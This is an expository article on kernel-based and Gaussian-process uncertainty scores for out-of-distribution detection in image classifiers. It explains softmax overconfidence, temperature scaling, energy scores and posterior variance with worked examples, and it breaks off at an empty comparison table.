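# Kernel-based uncertainty estimates for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

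## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and Gaussian processes: the background

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Detection is needed because a neural classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, assigns one of those classes to any input. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions and then, in a clinic, receives images of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion. Kernel-based detectors use a function called a kernel to measure how close a new input is to the training data, turn the result into an uncertainty score, and flag the input when the score is too high. A flagged input can go to a person or a second system instead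 of straight into a decision. The kernel is often part of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each of its predictions.

Researchers usually study the problem on lower-stakes tasks. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. A CIFAR-10 classifier given a house number must still choose one of its ten classes, all of which are wrong. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, ran this test on a network that mislabelled 8.87% of CIFAR-10's test images. The network assigned its chosen class an average probability of 0.949 on those test images and 0.800 on house numbers, so its confidence remained high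 even when no correct answer was available.

### From pixels to a label

The network reaches its label in stages. A series of layers transforms the pixels into successive vectors of activations, and the vector at the last hidden layer holds the input's features. In ResNet-18, a common image network, this vector has 512 entries. The final layer then forms a weighted sum of the features for each class and adds a constant; the results, one number per class, are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

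p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. The largest of them is the softmax confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities of the known classes must also add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Softmax confidence therefore measures how far one class leads the others, not whether any of them fits the input, and it can be high on unfamiliar inputs.

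An out-of-distribution detector can use a network's logits or the features from the layer before them. Softmax confidence is computed from the logits. Kernel methods for image classifiers mostly use the features, where the network has already grouped the training images roughly by class and distance has at least some chance of reflecting content.

### Ambiguous, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

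Classifiers can have trouble with familiar inputs that are ambiguous. An ambiguous input comes from the same source as the training data but supports more than one label, like a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. To study such cases, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits. For one of these, a classifier should split its probability between the plausible digits. The input should not be flagged as out-of-distribution, because the training data contains many similar examples.

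An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. OOD inputs are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 network, images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes of everyday things, are near, and images of house numbers are farther. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the training labels still apply, as when a network trained on photographs receives a cartoon of a cat. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the training classes, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane. Rejecting the airplane is the only good outcome, but many users would rather have the cartoon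 classified as a cat.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err. The change is usually small, limited to a maximum size ε called the perturbation budget, and a person would still give the input the same label. These inputs are difficult for any detector that relies on distance, because they are very close to ordinary images in pixel space. Hein and colleagues suggest that they are still typically OOD, lying just off the surface on which natural images fall, but competing explanations of adversarial examples differ on this.

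"From a different source" works as a definition for someone who knows where the images came from, but a detector has only the image, and there is no agreed definition for that case. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) stress that nobody can derive a guarantee for a detection method without one. They use two definitions. Under the first, an input is OOD if it is unlikely given p(x), the probability distribution that generates the training inputs. Under the second, it is OOD if it lies outside the support of p(x), the region where that distribution places any probability.

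Low density is an unreliable criterion for unfamiliar inputs in high dimensions. Take a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples fall at a distance of about 55 from it, because thousands of small deviations add up. A density threshold would therefore treat the centre as the most typical point, although samples almost never land near it. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, lists the belief that low p(x) means a lack of samples as an error in the field. Density also depends on the units of measurement. If a quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its square is far denser near 0 than near 1, though the data are the same. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022)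 prefers a definition based on the support because an invertible change of coordinates can distort a low-density region arbitrarily but leaves the support-based definition intact.

Defining OOD inputs as those outside the support of the training distribution also has a problem. D'Angelo and Henning observe that if natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all pixel arrays, a trace of camera noise can push a good photograph off it. Benchmark designers avoid this question by labelling one dataset in-distribution and another OOD. That is reasonable, but a published result then holds for a pair of datasets, while a deployed system might meet any input outside the training distribution.

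Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a feature-based detector tests whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, which is not always the same as whether the input comes from a different source. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn features that separate both from airplanes, so it may give an airplane features similar to a cat's. The objection applies to kernel methods as much as to any other detector built on a classifier's features. How often the problem occurs depends on the network and the data.

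### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number measuring their similarity. A similarity measure qualifies as a kernel only if inputs can be represented as vectors whose inner product always equals the measure's value. This condition ensures that the table of kernel values for any set of inputs is a valid covariance matrix, which Gaussian processes require. The vectors need not lie in the network's own feature space, though the kernel may take the network's features as its inputs.

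The most common choice here is the radial basis function kernel, or RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between x and x′ and l is the length scale. Two identical inputs have similarity 1. At a distance of one length scale the similarity is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. The length scale thus fixes what counts as near, and a poor choice can make every input look familiar or every input look strange.

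Whether distance is measured between pixels or features matters just as much. D'Angelo and Henning applied the RBF kernel directly to the pixels of handwritten digits, with a training set of 1,000 images, and found no length scale that worked well, because some OOD images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. This is why researchers are interested in measuring distance between features.

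A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Formally it is a collection of random variables, one for the function's value at each possible input, of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix it: a mean, which people usually set to zero, and a kernel, which supplies the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. For a set X of n training inputs, the prior, meaning the distribution before any labels come in, is

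f | X ~ N(0, K), with K_ij = k(x_i, x_j)

Here f is the list of the function's n values and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values.

With the RBF kernel, the function's value has a prior variance of 1 at every input. The values at two inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, so learning one considerably reduces the uncertainty about the other. At three length scales the correlation is 0.01, and learning one value barely reduces the uncertainty about the other. Updating the process on training data therefore reduces the variance close to the training inputs and leaves it almost unchanged far away. Kernel detectors use the variance after this update, called the posterior variance, as their score. In a classifier, the functions can take the place of the logits, with one function for each class.

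D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe the uncertainty of such a process as a constant minus p(x). It starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data. This links the GP score to the definition of "OOD" as low density, but the link is loose, and they expect it to weaken badly as the number of dimensions grows.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Posterior variance is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. A CIFAR-10 network should have high epistemic uncertainty about even a sharp picture of a house number, because its training data contain no house numbers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data themselves. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that nobody could tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, and more training photographs would not settle the matter. Mukhoti and colleagues propose a test based on this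 distinction. Epistemic uncertainty at an input should be high if the input is new and fall once the input is added to the training set and the model is updated, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only in-distribution, since a house number has no true split of probability between cat and truck for a network to learn.

Their experiment with Dirty-MNIST shows why a detector needs to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on the digits and then tested them on images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Softmax entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. It did not reliably flag clothing, because its value for the same garment could range from low to high depending on the training run. In a network trained to preserve distances, the density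 of the training data around an input's features separated clothing from digits, but not ambiguous digits from clear ones.

The usual alternative to kernel methods is the deep ensemble, a set of networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The ensemble averages their softmax outputs and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, though the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks.

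The standard calculation for an ensemble takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Researchers treat the difference as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose four networks sort cats from dogs. If each assigns 0.5 to both classes, the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is also 0.69, so the difference is 0. If two networks assign a probability of 1 to "cat" and the other two assign 1 to "dog", the average is the same even split, but each network's own entropy is 0. The difference is then 0.69, which reflects the disagreement between the networks.

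The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the recipe suggests. The uncertainty in a coin toss is normally called aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would make the outcome predictable, so the label depends on the model of the coin. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call current usage incoherent. They show that the entropy remainder can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and they find that density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities are all called "epistemic". Two papers that report "epistemic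 uncertainty" may therefore have measured different things.

Epistemic uncertainty does not automatically detect OOD inputs either. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs unlike anything in the training set. Uncertainty stays high far from the data only if the prior allows many functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere. The RBF kernel provides such a prior, but other kernels may not.

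### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each input and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. FPR95 ("false positive rate at 95%") is the share of OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, a false alarm rate of 5%. A lower FPR95 is better.

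AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. It doesn't require a threshold. If three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

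AUROC and FPR95 can leave very different impressions. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850 for the CIFAR-10 network and the house numbers, with softmax confidence as the score. This is "Good" on the rough scale in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, though Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) call their own scale debatable. The FPR95 was 0.783, so almost four in five house numbers went unflagged at a false alarm rate of 5%.

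Papers also define FPR95 in two ways, depending on which class they call "positive". The definition above treats in-distribution inputs as positive. If OOD inputs are positive instead, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. Suppose that 90% of OOD inputs score above every in-distribution input, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is then 9.5% with in-distribution inputs as positive, but 50% with OOD inputs as positive, because the threshold has to drop to the median in-distribution score to catch half of the remaining 10%.

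AUROC is 0.95 whichever class is treated as positive because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions for FPR95 in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies using different conventions cite one another without mentioning the difference. It is worth checking which dataset the 95% refers to before comparing two published FPR95 figures.

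## Why softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax confidence is the simplest OOD score for a neural classifier, since the network computes it anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for later detectors. Their method flags an input as OOD if its softmax confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" found that a classifier's highest softmax probability is misleading as a measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. A handwritten-digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so a threshold could catch much of the noise. These values are high partly because the exponential in softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences in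 probability. With ten classes, a logit that leads each of the other nine by 3 gets a probability of 0.69, and one that leads by 6 gets 0.98.

### Why the baseline works at all

Nothing in the softmax formula makes confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs, so the baseline's moderate success needs an explanation. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trace it to the features. Leaving out the added constants, which tend to be small, the logit for class k is

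z_k = ‖h‖ ‖w_k‖ cos θ_k

where h is the feature vector, w_k holds the final layer's weights for class k, and θ_k is the angle between the two. The length ‖h‖ reflects how strongly the learned features respond to the input. The largest cosine reflects how well their combination matches a known class. Both tend to be lower for OOD inputs. A network trained on animals and vehicles responds to the parts that tell these apart. A house number has few such parts, and they rarely occur in a combination that the network met in training.

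Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula. Suppose the K weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spread directions. Suppose also that the features have a cosine of c with the nearest weight vector and −1/(K − 1) with each of the others. Then

softmax confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖(c + 1/(K − 1)))]

With ten classes, ‖h‖ = 8 and c = 0.9, the confidence is 0.997. Halving ‖h‖ lowers it to 0.86, and lowering only c to 0.4 gives 0.87.

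An even spread of final-layer weights matters because a lopsided arrangement leaves less room for low-confidence features. To test this, Pearce and colleagues froze the final-layer weights of small networks in several arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three classes of handwritten digit. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights separated digits well from pictures of clothing. In another test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, each 9 pixels square. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all somewhat resembled digits.

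Random patterns are an easy test because nobody designed them to fool the network. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs until many looked like colour noise, while keeping the classifier's confidence near 1, and softmax confidence flagged none of them.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that, in a large family of networks, it approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling and ReLU or leaky ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

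Each ReLU unit is therefore either on, passing its input through, or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums that combine into a single affine function f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix and a is a vector of constants. The patterns of on and off units divide the input space into regions, each with its own V and a. There are finitely many regions because there are finitely many units. Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Max pooling adds regions but does not change the argument.

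Now multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx travels along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because convexity would place the stretch in between inside the region too. With only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit for class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of that region's V. Every logit is now a straight line in α. Let m be the class whose line has the largest slope. Its probability is

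p(class m) = 1 / [1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(−α(v_m − v_k) · x + a_k − a_m)]

As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence tends to 1. For example, with three classes whose slopes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and whose constants are 0, the confidence is 0.40 at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. The condition would fail, for example, if every unit in a layer without a skip connection switched off along the ray, because the logits would then be constant. "Almost every direction" excludes only directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope. The theorem also requires that α can grow without limit.

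Images don't meet that last condition, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for the handwritten-digit network, 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for the SVHN network. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers clipped scaled noise to the valid range, however, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a bounded range rules out arbitrarily high confidence, but confidence can apparently still be high enough to defeat a detector. The theorem does not explain these cases, because clipping the pixel values takes the input off the ray.

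A milder form of the scaling effect appears in ordinary photographs. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, multiplied the pixel values of one image by 0.7, 1 and 1.3 and got softmax confidences of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.97. Multiplying all the logits by a factor above 1 raises the largest probability, but their conclusion that inputs with larger values always get higher confidence is too strong. A network's bias terms keep its logits from growing in exact proportion to the input, and the scaling argument doesn't apply to comparisons between different images.

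Pearce and colleagues doubt that scaling accounts for many failures on images. Moving outward is the obvious way to create an outlier in a plot with two input dimensions, but a picture of a house number differs from a photograph of a ship in more than brightness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. To separate the causes of failure, they compared softmax entropy with an estimate of the density of the training features. They attributed an average of 4.2 points of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC to a combination of ambiguous training data and OOD features in high-confidence regions, and another 7.4 points to overlap between the features of OOD and training inputs.

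The overlap estimate includes any error in the density estimate, so it may be too high. Overlap still limits kernel methods, because a kernel score computed from the same features cannot detect a difference that those features don't preserve.

### What changes with an RBF output layer

The ray argument fails for a classifier whose logits are sums of kernel values:

f_k(x) = Σ_i c_ki exp(−d_i² / 2l²)

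Here d_i is the distance from x to the i-th training input, and c_ki is a learned weight. When x is far from all the training inputs, every kernel value is close to 0, so all the logits are also close to 0. Softmax then gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, summed over the training inputs. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

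r² ≥ 2l² ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

With ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this holds at distances of about 3.7 length scales or more. Subramanya and colleagues explain the contrast geometrically. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from a decision boundary, and that distance can grow without limit, whereas a point at infinity is about equally far from the examples of every class.

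This guarantee applies to distance in the space the kernel uses. Since distances between raw pixels work poorly for images, detectors usually apply the kernel to features, and an OOD input whose features resemble those of a training class can still get high confidence. Inputs far out along a ray are less of a problem because their features generally keep growing too, which moves them away from the training features and makes the kernel values approach 0.

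### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that modern networks are often overconfident even on in-distribution inputs. A calibrated classifier is correct on 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, and an overconfident one is correct on fewer. Training makes networks overconfident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence can still reduce the loss. One way to address this is to keep the network and adjust its probabilities.

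Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The user chooses the T that gives the correct labels of a held-out set the highest likelihood. For any single input, a higher temperature makes the prediction more uncertain and leaves the predicted class unchanged. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that entropy and many other measures of uncertainty increase with temperature.

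A detector needs to rank OOD inputs as more uncertain than in-distribution ones, and with two classes temperature scaling cannot change the ranking at all. The confidence is then

1 / [1 + exp(−|z_1 − z_2| / T)]

which increases with the gap between the logits at every temperature. The input with the larger gap always has the higher confidence, so AUROC and FPR95 stay exactly the same.

With three or more classes the order can change. Suppose one input has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, but at T = 10 they are 0.44 and 0.38. At very high temperatures, the confidence is approximately

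1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / KT

so the ranking depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes the success of ODIN, an early detector that used temperature scaling, to this move from softmax probabilities back towards logits.

None of this guarantees sensible confidence on OOD inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out set and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and the fitted temperature carries no information about other distributions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which calibration worsened under distribution shift. In the ray argument, dividing the logits by T only means α must be about T times larger to reach the same confidence. Also, if the classifier makes no errors on the held-out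 set, perhaps because the set is small, the best-fitting temperature is 0, which makes every prediction fully confident.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by computing

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

usually with T = 1, and flagging inputs with high energy. The energy is close to the largest logit with its sign reversed. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, while −6, −9 and −10 give 5.93, although the softmax probabilities are identical. In Liu and colleagues' own example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

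At T = 1, the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. In-distribution inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, but ordinary classifier training does not ensure this. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits lowers the energy by that constant without changing the training loss. The score therefore relies on an empirical tendency of trained networks to give familiar inputs larger logits. The ray argument also applies to energy. If the winning logit has a positive slope along the ray, energy falls without limit as α grows, and the input appears increasingly familiar.

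### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity in one number

Softmax entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, can be high because an input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. On an ambiguous input, the network lowers its training loss by splitting its probability among the plausible classes. On an unfamiliar input, no training example determines the output, so the entropy may be high or low.

Mukhoti and colleagues saw the Dirty-MNIST pattern again when they trained five networks on the same one-dimensional data. All five had high softmax entropy where the classes overlapped, but their entropies differed in a gap with no training data. Only this disagreement distinguished the gap, and it cannot be measured from a single network's entropy.

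Ambiguous data also make it harder to set a threshold. Suppose one in ten in-distribution inputs has its predicted probability split evenly between two classes, giving an entropy of 0.69, and the rest have lower entropy. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs must accept inputs with an entropy of 0.69, so it will also accept an OOD input with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, whose entropy is 0.50.

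This helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict, which *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) compares. Mukhoti and colleagues found softmax entropy unreliable on data with many ambiguous digits, while Pearce and colleagues found it reasonably useful on standard datasets with few ambiguous images. Even in Pearce and colleagues' experiments, feature density did better on average.

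Lust and Condurache (2020) write in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that most uncertainty scores mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and that low uncertainty does not show that the network can handle an input. Using a kernel does not necessarily solve the problem. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that if an RBF output layer compares each input with one central point per class, an ambiguous input may fall between two of these points and look far from both. Its score then resembles that of an OOD input, even if the training set contains many examples like it.

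## Computing a kernel uncertainty score from a network's features

A detector that compares an input with all the training examples, rather than with one central point per class, is less likely to flag an ambiguous input as unfamiliar. All the scores in this section can be added to a trained classifier because they use features the network already computes.

### From stored features to a score

The first two steps happen once, and the other three repeat for every new input.

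1. Run the training inputs through the network and store their feature vectors, z_1 to z_n, usually from the last hidden layer.
2. Choose a kernel. For a Gaussian process, also compute the similarity between every pair of stored vectors.
3. Run the new input through the network to get its feature vector z.
4. Compute the similarity k(z, z_i) between z and each stored vector.
5. Convert the n similarities into one number and compare it with a threshold.

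The features take little memory to store. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and 512 features for each come to about 100 megabytes. ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1.2 million training images. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, stored 1,536 features for each of them in 5 gigabytes, which fits in a workstation's memory. The table of pairwise similarities takes far more memory because it grows with the square of the number of training images. It has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and more than a trillion for ImageNet, so Gaussian processes on large datasets need approximations.

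The training images are an imperfect reference set because the network was fitted to them, so their features may be more tightly grouped than those of new images from the same source. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) measures distances to held-out images instead. At each layer, the method finds the nearest held-out images and tests whether those of one class are significantly closer than those of another. It then combines the results across layers and declines to classify the input if no class stands out. It can also decline an ambiguous input that is equally close to two classes, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that the input is OOD.

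### The posterior variance

With a Gaussian process, the score is the posterior variance at z:

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The first term, k(z, z), is the prior variance, which is 1 everywhere for the RBF kernel. The column k* lists the n similarities between z and the stored vectors, and k*ᵀ is the same list as a row. K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the stored vectors. The term σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, adds the assumed variance of the noise in the training labels, σ², to each diagonal entry of K. The second term as a whole is the amount by which the training data reduce the variance. More noise makes each training example less informative, so the reduction is smaller. A positive σ² also keeps K + σ²I invertible when two training images have identical features.

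The labels do not appear in this formula. They enter only the posterior mean, which is the process's prediction:

mean(z) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where y lists the training labels as numbers. Someone could shuffle all the labels and, with the same features and kernel, every variance would stay the same. For regression, then, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on what they are. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, warn that this makes the variance unreliable as a literal error bar unless the kernel suits the function being learned, and they recommend using the labels to choose the kernel. A detector needs less than that, because it only has to rank inputs. Labels still influence its score indirectly, since the network learned its features from them.

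With ten classes, one can fit ten regressions, each with a target of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. If they share a kernel and a noise level, their variances are identical for any given input, so the detector needs to compute only one variance per input.

The formula is exact for numeric labels with Gaussian noise, but not for class labels. As D'Angelo and Henning note, a Gaussian process with a logistic output has no closed-form posterior. Its approximate variance generally does depend on the labels. In their experiments on pairs of digits, they avoid the problem by treating the labels as the numbers −1 and 1. Another option is to leave classification to the network and use the regression variance only to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Chen, Sung and Kusari (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, fit a multi-class Gaussian process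 to the network's outputs before softmax and base their score on its predictive distribution. They need no OOD examples to set it up.

### A worked example

Suppose that a network has a single feature and that its two training inputs have feature values of 0 and 1. The kernel is an RBF with l = 1, and σ² = 0.01. The two training points have a similarity of exp(−0.5) = 0.6065, so

K + σ²I = [1.01, 0.6065; 0.6065, 1.01]

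with a semicolon separating the rows.

Take a new input at z = 0.5. Its similarity to each training point is exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. Because the two similarities are equal, the second term of the variance simplifies to

2 × 0.8825² / (1.01 + 0.6065) = 0.964

and the variance is about 0.036. The division matters. The squared similarities alone add up to 1.56, which would make the variance negative. The two training points are similar to each other and so provide partly the same information, and the matrix inverse keeps the formula from counting it twice.

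An input at z = 3 has similarities of 0.011 and 0.135 to the training points. The second term is 0.026, so the variance is about 0.974, close to the prior variance of 1.

Now suppose that the training points belong to different classes and that the classifier gives the class at 1 a probability of

1 / [1 + exp(−4(z − 0.5))]

This is 0.5 at z = 0.5 and 0.99995 at z = 3. The first input lies between two known examples, so it is familiar but hard to classify. The second is far from both examples and from the decision boundary. A detector based on softmax confidence would flag the first and accept the second, while one based on variance would do the opposite.

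An out-of-distribution input can also have low variance. Suppose the network was trained on cats and dogs and maps a picture of an airplane to z = 0.5. The variance is again 0.036, because the formula uses only the feature value, so the detector accepts the airplane. Softmax confidence is low at this point, so a detector based on it would reject the airplane. If the airplane were mapped to z = 1 instead, the variance would be 0.01 and the confidence 0.88, so both detectors might miss it. Researchers call this feature collapse, when unlike inputs have overlapping features, and solving it requires different features.

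### The variance as a distance

With a single training point at distance d from the input, the RBF variance is

1 − exp(−d²/l²) / (1 + σ²)

which always increases with d. Ranking inputs by variance is then the same as ranking them by distance, and both scores have the same AUROC and FPR95.

With more than one training point, the variance also depends on how the points are arranged. In the worked example, inputs at 0.5 and 1.5 are both 0.5 from the nearest training point, but the variance is 0.036 at 0.5, which has training points on both sides, and 0.164 at 1.5. With only one training point, also 0.5 away, the variance would be 0.229.

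The general case has a geometric interpretation. A kernel is an inner product, so each feature vector z has a counterpart φ(z) in the kernel's own space, with k(z, z′) as the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′). Suppose we try to reproduce φ(z) as a weighted sum of the training vectors φ(z_i). The squared error is

‖φ(z) − Σ_i w_i φ(z_i)‖² = k(z, z) − 2wᵀk* + wᵀKw

where w lists the weights. Nobody has to compute φ itself, because the right-hand side contains only kernel values. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Kw = k*, or w = K⁻¹k*. Substituting this back leaves

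k(z, z) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

which is the posterior variance with σ² = 0. The noise-free variance is therefore the squared distance from φ(z) to the span of the training data, meaning the set of all weighted sums of the training vectors. To get the formula with noise, add a penalty of σ²‖w‖² to the squared error before minimising. The noise thus discourages reconstructions that need large weights.

Kanagawa and colleagues give a second interpretation of the noise-free variance. Its square root is the largest error at z that can result from interpolating a function's values at the training points, among all functions whose norm in the kernel's space is at most 1. Rougher functions have larger norms. In the worked example, the largest error is 0.17 at z = 0.5 and 0.99 at z = 3. Because this maximum is taken over all these functions, it does not depend on the labels that any one of them produced.

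Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) uses a truncated version of the same distance. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean of the training vectors and keep only the q directions in which these vectors vary most. Their score is the reconstruction error, the distance between an input's vector and its projection onto those directions. With the same kernel, this error is never smaller than the distance to the full span, because the smaller space lies inside the span. Truncation can help because an unusual training image may add a direction to the span that typical images do not share.

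### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps:

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σ_i K_h(z − z_i)

The kernel K_h is scaled to integrate to 1, and its bandwidth h plays the same role as the length scale. With an RBF kernel, the estimate is proportional to the average similarity between z and the stored vectors. A detector flags inputs with low estimates.

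D'Angelo and Henning connect this to the posterior variance by writing the latter as

k(z, z) − Σ_i β_i k(z, z_i), with β = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The sum resembles a density estimate, although its weights β_i change with z. These weights can be negative, contrary to the paper's claim. At z = 3 in the worked example, the weights are −0.11 for the training point at 0 and 0.20 for the one at 1. Adding a training point never increases the variance, but the individual terms of the sum do not show how much each point contributes.

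The worked example also shows that the scores can rank inputs differently:

| Feature value z | Distance to nearest training point | Average similarity | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
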